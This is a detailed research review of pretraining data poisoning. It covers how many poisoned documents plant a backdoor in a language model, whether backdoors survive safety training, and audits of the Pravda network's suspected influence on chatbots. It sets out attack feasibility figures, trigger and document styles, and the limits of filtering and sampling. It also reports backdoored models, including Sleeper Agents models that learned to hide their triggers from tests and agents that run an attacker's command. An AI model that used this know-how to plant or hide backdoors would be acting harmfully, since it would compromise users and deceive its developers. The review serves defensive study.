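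Training settings made a bigger difference than the amount of data. Lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. An outsider doesn't know these settings, so they can't count on any particular number being enough.

### Why the number might stay constant

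Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by the extra clean text these models train on. This fits earlier work by Bowen and colleagues, who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because extra clean text also made little difference when the size stayed the same.

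A simpler explanation may be that clean text rarely contradicts a backdoor. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary writing, the rest of the corpus contains no examples of what should normally follow it. Another thousand pages about cooking or football add no counterexamples, although training on them may slowly weaken the backdoor as the weights change.

On this view, the number of poisoned documents needed should grow with the corpus when clean text covers the same topic as the poison. Claims about well-known companies are an example, since a larger corpus contains more ordinary writing about them. The belief-manipulation experiments of Graf and colleagues offer a rough check. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with a fixed percentage poisoned, so the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, the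 largest model should have shifted much further towards the favoured company. Before fine-tuning, all the models shifted by roughly the same amount, which fits better with the percentage being what matters.

This evidence has two weaknesses. At the higher poisoning rates, the shift may have been almost as large as it could get. Each experiment also repeated the same 40 short passages many times, and the extra repetitions may have taught the larger models little. A proper test would plant a fixed number of passages in corpora of increasing size, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors.

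Two theoretical papers from September 2026 bear on the question, but neither derives a number of documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how poison affects a model's predictions on ordinary text, not whether a backdoor works. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

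where *ε* is the poisoned share of the tokens, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. If *C* and *a* stay the same, keeping the damage constant means keeping the percentage constant, so the number of poisoned documents has to grow in step with the corpus. The old assumption may therefore be right for an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse.

Halder and colleagues also solve a simplified model in which each training sample informs only one of many quantities to be learned. A single poisoned sample can overwhelm the clean samples for the same quantity if there are only a few, but its effect is diluted if there are many. In one version of the model, cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the damage about threefold when clean samples are scarce and tenfold when they are plentiful.

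A rare trigger resembles an extreme case of scarcity, because the clean text contains no examples of it, however large the corpus. By this analogy, as the corpus grows, the number of poisoned documents needed would stay constant for a rare trigger but increase for a common topic. Halder and colleagues don't make this argument, and their model contains no triggers.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) model a trigger using a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the poisoned share of the data and on the trigger's strength, meaning how far it moves an input. If the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the trigger must be ten times as strong against a model that can't adapt its internal features, but only about three times as strong against one that can, as modern networks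 do.

Seddik and Seddik call this the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant number of poisoned documents. It explains why a smaller share might be enough, but not why the number would stay constant. With the trigger's strength held fixed, their equations require a fixed percentage of poisoned documents. But Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for small and large corpora and found that the percentage could fall more than twentyfold.

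### How far the result extends

The study's experiments ranged from 6 billion training tokens to 260 billion for the largest model, a factor of 43, with little sign that the number of poisoned documents needed was rising. Olmo 3's mix is about 23 times the upper figure, GPT-6 Astra's data is at least 38 times, and JoyAI-LLM Flash trained on about 80 times as much. A steep rise just beyond the tested range would be surprising, but nobody has published a test at commercial scale.

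Many developers also train well past the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which widens the gaps between a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 250 documents, the 13-billion-parameter run had one about every billion tokens, whereas JoyAI-LLM Flash's data would have one about every 83 billion. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a model might partly forget each document before training reaches the next. With 250 documents, their runs at half and double the Chinchilla-optimal amount tested gaps of only up to about 320 million tokens.

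The behaviours were also simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex ones, such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety measures, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. Hu and colleagues have since tested a more dangerous behaviour, making an agent run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never produced the command at any of three model sizes, even with 32 attempts per test.

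Larger numbers of poisoned documents gave uneven results. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the rate over 32 attempts was 0.6% for a model with 600 million parameters, 20.8% for one with 1.7 billion, and 0.8% for one with 4 billion. The amount of clean text increased with model size, as in the main runs of Souly and colleagues. These rates should be similar if 50,000 documents have the same effect at every scale. But each rate comes from a single training run, and repeated runs elsewhere in the same study differed by a factor of five, so the rates can't establish a trend in either direction.

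The failure at 250 is more informative, though its cause is unclear. Either 250 documents were too few to teach the command, or post-training removed what they had taught. The second is possible because Hu and colleagues tested finished agents, whereas Souly and colleagues measured gibberish immediately after pretraining. In both cases, the 250-document figure doesn't carry over to this more harmful behaviour.

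### Whether getting in is the real obstacle

Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the result could encourage attackers, but argued that it would help defenders more. It said that an attacker's main problem was getting a particular text into a laboratory's training data, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

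Software can write 250 poisoned documents in minutes, but getting that many into the pretraining data would take about 190,000 attempts, based on estimates by Graf and colleagues.

But the number of documents needed matters because inclusion is uncertain. If poisoning Olmo 3 took 0.1% of its tokens, the attacker would need to get 3.5 million documents included. At the same 0.13% chance of inclusion, that would take about 2.7 billion attempts, more than the number of pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive. Needing a fixed number of documents instead of a percentage turns an absurd campaign into one that Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

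The example of the bigger page also has weaknesses. Nobody has shown that one page of 420,000 tokens works as well as 250 separate documents, and the results on crowded batches suggest that it might not if training processes many pieces of the page together. Filters for length and repetition might also remove such a long page, and someone posting comments on other people's sites can't make them as long as they like.

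Souly and colleagues had other reasons for publishing. The attacks were already in the literature, the team released no code or data, and it hadn't shown an attack that survives realistic post-training. Anthropic added that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the model. This argument holds well for a laboratory about to train a new model, but less well for models already in use or corpora already published.

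### What a defender should count

If a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, adding clean text offers little protection. Filtering still helps, but its success depends on how many poisoned documents remain, and so on how many there were to begin with as well as the percentage removed. The last column of the table uses 100 remaining documents as the target because 100 poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor in every run by Souly and colleagues.

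| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Left after removing 99% | Removal rate needed to leave 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | 99.96% |

A filter that removes 99% of the poison would stop the smallest of these campaigns but might fail against the other two. Neither 100 nor 250 documents is a safe limit for every model, because the number an attack needs varies with the behaviour and the training settings. A defender who reduces the number that gets through can still force an attacker to plant many more.

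The count should also include only documents that teach the same behaviour. If a hundred unrelated attackers each get five documents into a corpus, they have planted 500 in total, but no more than five teach any one backdoor. Defenders therefore have more reason to look for groups of documents that share an unusual feature than to estimate the total amount of suspicious text.

Checking a random sample would very likely miss an attack of this size. If 250 of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix were poisoned, a developer who examined a million documents at random, and recognised poison every time, would have only about a 6% chance of finding any.

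## Judging whether a backdoor survives safety training

If a developer can't find 250 poisoned documents among billions, post-training might still weaken the backdoor they planted, but only indirectly. Post-training changes how a model answers almost everything, and safety training works directly against harmful behaviour. But the developer's examples almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so they don't correct the planted behaviour on the inputs that set it off. The backdoor weakens only if what the model learns from ordinary inputs carries over to triggered ones, or if the weight changes happen to disturb it.

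Researchers have reported results ranging from near-complete removal of backdoors by safety training to near-complete survival. Much of the difference seems to come from what they planted, how they planted it, and whether the safety training covered anything similar.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Interest in the question grew after Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated another, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Others reacted to a fixed marker. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, in which case their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

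Hubinger's team then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning the models on safe answers, by rewarding helpful, honest and harmless answers through reinforcement learning, and by adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond safely to them. None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably.

Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that some models learned to recognise their triggers more exactly. They behaved well on prompts that merely resembled the trigger, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Reinforcement learning could also leave a backdoor intact. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that in one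 configuration the model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a sign that the model had become more capable.

According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the result, backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

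But Hubinger's team planted the behaviour by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider who can only publish web pages can't do. The experiments show that safety training may fail once a model has thoroughly learned a backdoor, but not whether poisoned pages scattered through a web corpus could teach a model a backdoor that thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues set out to test this.

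### Four aims planted in the pretraining corpus

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues published experiments with models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data to make them helpful and safe. The team called an attack persistent if it still had a measurable effect after this training, compared with an unpoisoned model. This standard is lenient, because an attack that rarely worked could still count as persistent.

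Three of the four attacks met it:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- The backdoor that makes a model repeat its confidential instructions leaked more of them than a handwritten extraction prompt got from clean models, in every model with more than a billion parameters. This test used the best of up to ten attempts.
- Belief manipulation also lasted. The team had planted 50 product preferences and 50 false factual comparisons, and the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, on questions they hadn't seen in training.

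The jailbreak backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. A separate safety classifier showed no consistent difference between the answers of poisoned and clean models.

Post-training hadn't returned those models to normal, however. When the trigger was present, they often produced incoherent text where a clean model would have answered coherently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original OLMo models, may have been too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. The experiment therefore can't show whether safety training removed the models' willingness to comply or whether they were never able to carry out the planted behaviour properly. A more capable model might be able to carry it out.

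The team repeated only the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% of tokens as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. The study doesn't show that 0.001% is enough for attacks that steal instructions or implant false beliefs.

### How further training weakens a backdoor

A poisoned page can appear at any point in pretraining, and the model usually trains on a lot of clean text afterwards. Souly and colleagues tested how this affects the language-switching backdoor in their Pythia models. They poisoned the models until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens). The attack success rate fell slowly during this clean training.

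In a run that they poisoned close to the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic:

attack success rate ≈ *a* − *b* log *t*,

where *t* is the number of clean training steps, and *a* and *b* are constants for that run. Going from 10 clean steps to 100 therefore weakens the backdoor about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The run had only about a thousand clean steps, so the formula can't tell a developer when a backdoor would disappear from a commercial model. It does suggest that the last traces take far longer to remove than the first.

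How quickly a backdoor fades also depends on how the model learned it. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures of clean and poisoned data that each produced success rates near 100%. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A high success rate immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor predictor of how long the backdoor will last.

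Clean training also made the backdoor harder to discover by accident, as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*. Immediately after poisoning, some of the models switched language in response to lookalikes of the trigger as well as the trigger itself. Continued clean training quickly stopped the response to lookalikes, but the real trigger still worked.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger. With 2,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate in the Pythia model fell almost to zero. About 100 reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo but did not eliminate it. A developer using this method wouldn't need to know the trigger, but would need to guess what kind of misbehaviour to train against.

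Backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests often survive safety training poorly, possibly because developers already train against such compliance. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted this kind of backdoor in four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters by poisoning their fine-tuning data. Altering 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data then brought the rate close to zero in all four models with either of two standard methods.

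Sanderson and colleagues describe these backdoors as deactivated rather than eliminated. When they also poisoned the preference data, the behaviour came back, even in a setting where poisoning either stage alone had failed. Some trace of the original backdoor must therefore have remained. An outsider who can only edit web pages couldn't tamper with the preference data, but the result still shows that a success rate of zero doesn't prove the backdoor is gone.

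Even for harmful requests, results from one kind of model don't reliably predict results from another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that renewed safety training cut a backdoor's success rate from 56% to 6% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the rate stayed high in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

Agents go through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. Zhan and colleagues started with coding agents that leaked confidential data whenever they met a trigger. Clean fine-tuning on ordinary software tasks reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 tests with one attempt each, so the changes after reinforcement learning are too small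 to distinguish from chance. This is unsurprising if the agents never met the trigger during that stage, because leaking data would then never have reduced their reward.

In that study the attacker supplied the whole model, so the backdoor started out much stronger than someone poisoning web data could count on. Hu and colleagues' agents are closer to models trained on a tampered web corpus.

### Agents trained on a poisoned web corpus

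In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, including 15,000 on safety. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks with checkable solutions.

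The planted behaviour was producing the command that hands control of the user's machine to the attacker. One trigger was ordinary text that can occur in a user's request, and the other was a planted rare string. The table shows results after all post-training for the more effective of two styles of poisoned document, averaged over three runs that differed only in their random settings.

| Parameters | Trigger | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Range across three runs | Success in a single attempt |
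| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | Naturally occurring | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Naturally occurring | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Naturally occurring | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Planted rare string | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Planted rare string | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Planted rare string | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

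The largest model issued the attacker's command in about half of all attempts when the natural trigger was present, which is a serious failure even without allowing 32 attempts. With the rare string, it did so in fewer than one attempt in fifty.

Success also depends heavily on the prompt. If every attempt with the rare string at 4 billion parameters had the same small chance of success, equal to the single-attempt rate, more than a third of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Those prompts produced it in about one in six attempts on average. A tester who tries one prompt many times may therefore never see the command, and would learn more by spreading the same number of attempts over many prompts.

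Fine-tuning made the backdoor much easier to activate. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the 32-attempt rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It stayed near that level after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the rate from 2.9% to 55.9%. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once the models learned that format through fine-tuning, they could act on what they had learned from the poisoned data.

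A developer who tested only the base model would therefore have underestimated the danger. "Survival" is also an awkward word for this result, since the behaviour hardly appeared before post-training.

Safety training probably had little effect because it didn't address the backdoor behaviour, in which the agent issued a dangerous command in response to an innocent request. The safety examples and preference pairs came from a collection of conversations about being helpful and harmless, and they taught the model to decline harmful requests. Reinforcement learning did involve shell commands, but it rewarded correct solutions to tasks without the trigger.

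The poisoned agents also did ordinary work about as well as clean ones. On 300 shell tasks, the 4-billion-parameter poisoned models began the command correctly 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They reproduced the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Clean models never produced the attacker's command, even with the trigger present.

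Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison in the largest model, using the rare string. With poison at 0.0005% of tokens, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The command appeared in 0.07% of individual attempts, or about 22 of 32,000 outputs. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was present but weak.

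The 1.4% result comes from one training run. Another single run with twenty times as much poison had a lower rate, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance differences between runs. The 1.4% result is evidence that a trace can last at that poisoning rate, but we can't tell much from it about how often this happens.

### Why size points in opposite directions

Larger models were easier to poison in the main runs by Hu and colleagues, but they lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning in experiments that Graf and colleagues published in July 2026. The table shows Graf and colleagues' results with 0.1% of tokens poisoned. The shift is how many percentage points more often a model favours the attacker's chosen company than a clean model of the same size does.

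| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The overall fall is clear, but the two largest models should count as roughly equal. Their scores come from only 20 test pairs for each of three pairs of companies, so a difference of one or two points means little. Graf and colleagues saw a similar decline with two other ways of writing the poison, and with one of them the effect disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters.

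Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Graf and colleagues compared each model's bias before and after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues' trend concerns how often the final agent misbehaves. A larger model can learn more from the poison, lose a larger share of that effect in fine-tuning, and still end up no less affected than a small one. This happened at Graf and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%. Before fine-tuning, the shift in bias grew with model size from 3.0 points to 11.2. Afterwards, it was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest, with no steady trend between them.

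The 32-attempt measure exaggerates small chances, but it doesn't explain why success rises with size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, because the single-attempt rate with the natural trigger rises even more steeply, from 0.7% to 50.9%.

The planted behaviours also respond differently to fine-tuning. A preference between two aircraft makers affects answers to ordinary questions, which fine-tuning changes directly, whereas a backdoor depends on an input that the fine-tuning data doesn't contain. Producing the command also takes skills that a small model may lack, such as following the agent's format and reproducing a long string exactly. A larger model has more of these skills, so it may be better at carrying out what it learned, even if it doesn't remember the poison any better.

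This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They measured the preference in much the same way as Graf and colleagues, by comparing the probabilities of two answers. The teams used different fine-tuning data and trained their models for different lengths of time, and either could explain why their results differ.

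The training designs also differ in how much data they gave models of different sizes. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of poison and the same amount of clean text, whereas Graf and colleagues gave larger models more of both and then fine-tuned every model on the same examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example. If so, this should apply to clean fine-tuning examples as well as poisoned ones. Clean fine-tuning might then overwrite more of the backdoor in a larger model, though neither Hu's team nor Graf's tested this.

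The two sets of models also hardly overlap in size. Graf and colleagues' largest model is smaller than Hu and colleagues' middle one, so both trends could hold within the range of sizes each group tested.

Other experiments show no consistent effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their instructions, but saw no clear effect of size on the other three attacks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares methods of planting a backdoor in an existing model. With one standard method, persistence under further fine-tuning fell from as much as 91% in a model with 500 million parameters to 4% in one with 1.5 billion. With another method, persistence rose with size, although the attack worked only about half the time. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found no clear trend in attack success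 between 1 and 4 billion parameters.

The results of Zhan and colleagues don't form a trend with model size either. They measured 20% at 7 billion parameters and less at both 3 and 30 billion. The 30-billion-parameter model also uses only about 3 billion parameters for any one token, so it isn't obvious which number should count as its size.

A developer therefore can't tell from size alone whether a backdoor will last. For an agent that runs commands, the results of Hu and colleagues deserve more weight, because they tested that behaviour through a complete training process. For a planted opinion, the evidence from Graf and colleagues conflicts with that from Zhang and colleagues, so a developer would have to test the finished model.

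### Similar amounts of poison, very different results

The type of behaviour matters at least as much as the amount of poison. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, but got the planted command in fewer than one in a thousand triggered attempts.

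That comparison isn't entirely fair, because Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish before any post-training. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the earlier study as evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training.

The gibberish experiments by Zhang and colleagues are a better comparison, since their models had also trained on 100 billion tokens and then gone through clean fine-tuning and preference training. The gibberish backdoor clearly survived with 1 million poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues' largest agent, trained with 10 million, produced the attacker's command on only 0.8% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

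Gibberish is probably easier to plant than an attacker's command because almost any nonsense counts as success. The model only has to learn to stop writing normally after the trigger. To run the command, it must reproduce one exact address inside a working instruction, in a format that first appears during fine-tuning. Repeating a prompt or switching language is probably harder to plant than gibberish but easier than the command, although no experiment has compared all these behaviours in the same models with the same amount of poison.

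The style of the poisoned documents also affects how often a backdoor works. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the natural trigger had a success rate of 92.7% with the more effective style and 3.2% (over 32 attempts) with the less effective one, given the same amount of poison and the same post-training. A developer who tests a defence against one published set of poisoned documents may therefore misjudge how well it would work against another.

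### Open questions at commercial scale

The largest models put through both poisoned pretraining and clean post-training in these experiments had 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great in commercial models, which are far larger, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They acknowledge that confirming this would take bigger training runs than they could afford.

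Results from three model sizes are weak evidence for that forecast. The averages rise steadily with model size, but the ranges across repeated runs overlap in several cases, and the single runs with 50,000 documents show no steady rise. An agent ten or a hundred times larger could be more vulnerable, but these results don't establish how much more.

Commercial models also go through more training after the main pretraining stage. Many developers now finish pretraining on a smaller selection of high-quality text, as the Olmo 3 team did. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently through such a stage.

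Training on selected high-quality text late in pretraining could weaken a backdoor or reinforce it. If the selected text is clean, this stage works like the continued clean training that slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoor, and it might work better because the text resembles the tasks the finished model will do. But if poisoned documents pass as high-quality text, the model would see them again late in pretraining, with less clean text afterwards to weaken the backdoor. A developer therefore has good reason to check this smaller selection more carefully than the rest of the corpus.

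Post-training also uses more data in practice. The supervised fine-tuning in Hu and colleagues' experiments can't have exceeded about 3 billion tokens, even counting repeats, whereas post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion. More training would probably weaken a backdoor further. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a backdoor for harmful requests faded almost completely after training on 100,000 unrelated, harmless examples. But judging by Zhan and colleagues' results, adding more reinforcement learning may help much less than one would expect from the token count.

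Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, so they also don't know whether poisoned web data could teach an agent more complex behaviour, such as writing subtle flaws suited to each program it edits.

Developers of commercial models could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones still work in the finished model. Such a test would use the developer's real data, late-stage selection and post-training, which outside researchers can't reproduce. It would have to include both gibberish and a behaviour that resembles a command, since whether one survives is a poor guide to whether the other will.

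## Looking for poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers who run a poisoning experiment know what they planted and what to look for in the model. Someone who suspects poisoning in a commercial chatbot has to work backwards from its answers, usually without seeing the training data. To conclude that an attacker poisoned the model through its pretraining corpus, an investigator would have to establish four things:

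1. Somebody published the material before the developer collected its data.
2. The material got into that model's corpus, and not merely into a public archive such as Common Crawl.
3. The model behaves as the material would teach it to.
4. It still does so when it can't search the web.

The investigator would also need evidence of intent, since NIST's definition of poisoning excludes accidents. Publication is usually easy to prove, and anyone who can turn search off can check the last condition. It is harder to show that the text entered the training corpus, because the leading laboratories don't let outsiders inspect theirs. The hot-dog hoax described on Schneier on Security fails this test because chatbots repeated it within a day, too soon for it to have been in their pretraining data.

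### Domains that changed hands

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison image datasets. They looked for domains that had changed owner since a dataset came out and now served different pictures.

The researchers had the original images for Conceptual Captions, and they examined every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. When the researchers counted any change to a file, they found two more domains, but these still had their original owners, who had let the registrations lapse for a time and had re-encoded their images.

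LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files, so the researchers compared numerical summaries of the images. By August 2022, 183 million images on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains differed from the originals. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

This search would probably have caught a crude, large-scale attack. But it covered only a few thousand domains, about a tenth of a percent of those with changed images, and an attacker who altered a thousand pictures across several sites would probably not rank among the top 700. The search also ended before the team published its paper and drew attention to the method.

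### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign against language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites have very few readers, and The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

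Millions of pages with so few readers suggest that the publisher is writing for software, a tactic some researchers call "LLM grooming". But the software could just as well be a search engine as a training crawler.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. They wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the claims came from search, although many people took the result as proof of poisoned training data.

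Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute the grooming account. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure ones, and counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited Pravda in support of a false claim.

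All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to data voids, topics with so few reliable pages that a chatbot uses whatever it can find. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

That argument is good evidence about search but weak evidence about training. A chatbot that cites a page has normally just fetched it, while one that learned a claim in pretraining would state it without a link. In the study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. So Pravda pages fetched during the conversation can't easily explain most of those answers. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or agreed with a leading question.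 Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rule out other mechanisms and that the sample was small.

Data voids and grooming can also occur together. If a topic has so few good pages that a search engine returns only Pravda's version, a pretraining corpus would also contain little to contradict that version.

### Later audits, and why their numbers differ

Two more recent audits also concern Russian claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), citing The Observer, reports that the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation under EU sanctions. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics it had identified as data voids and published the results in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

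| Audit | Models tested | Basis of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, some broad and some narrow | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | Data voids promoted by Kremlin-aligned sites | 70% and 71% |

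These figures don't show that the problem grew from 5% to 70%. GDI chose subjects on which it expected the models to do badly, and it counted an answer even if the model attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers on contested claims. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%.

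Training can't explain some of these answers. One question was whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, a claim that Russian media carried in July 2026. Mistral answered that it had "as of August 2026", far too soon for a new pretraining run to have included the claim.

GDI also came close to testing whether search was responsible, although turning search off would have been a cleaner test. GDI instead gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers; with it, they appeared for one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. Claude could still find other pages that made the same claims, so this result doesn't establish that the claims were already in the model. Such pages are common. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues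 (2026) had trained coders label 2,183 search results in nine languages. They found that a blocklist missed most of the results supporting Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites also carried those narratives.

### Evidence from the training data

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines the data rather than the chatbots. It reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia editors had cited some Pravda pages as sources, so the pages may also influence models through Wikipedia.

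Forty thousand pages is many more than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. But for claims about subjects that other pages cover, the share of the data probably matters more than the number of pages. In a crawl as large as the one behind Olmo 3, 40,000 pages would be about 0.000016% of the documents. The lowest poisoning rate that Graf and colleagues tested was roughly 60 times that, although they counted tokens rather than documents. Pravda's share of the relevant pages could be far higher on an obscure subject.

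DFRLab then tested what a model had memorised. It gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, an openly available Meta model without search, and checked whether the model could continue the text. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab used older propaganda. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

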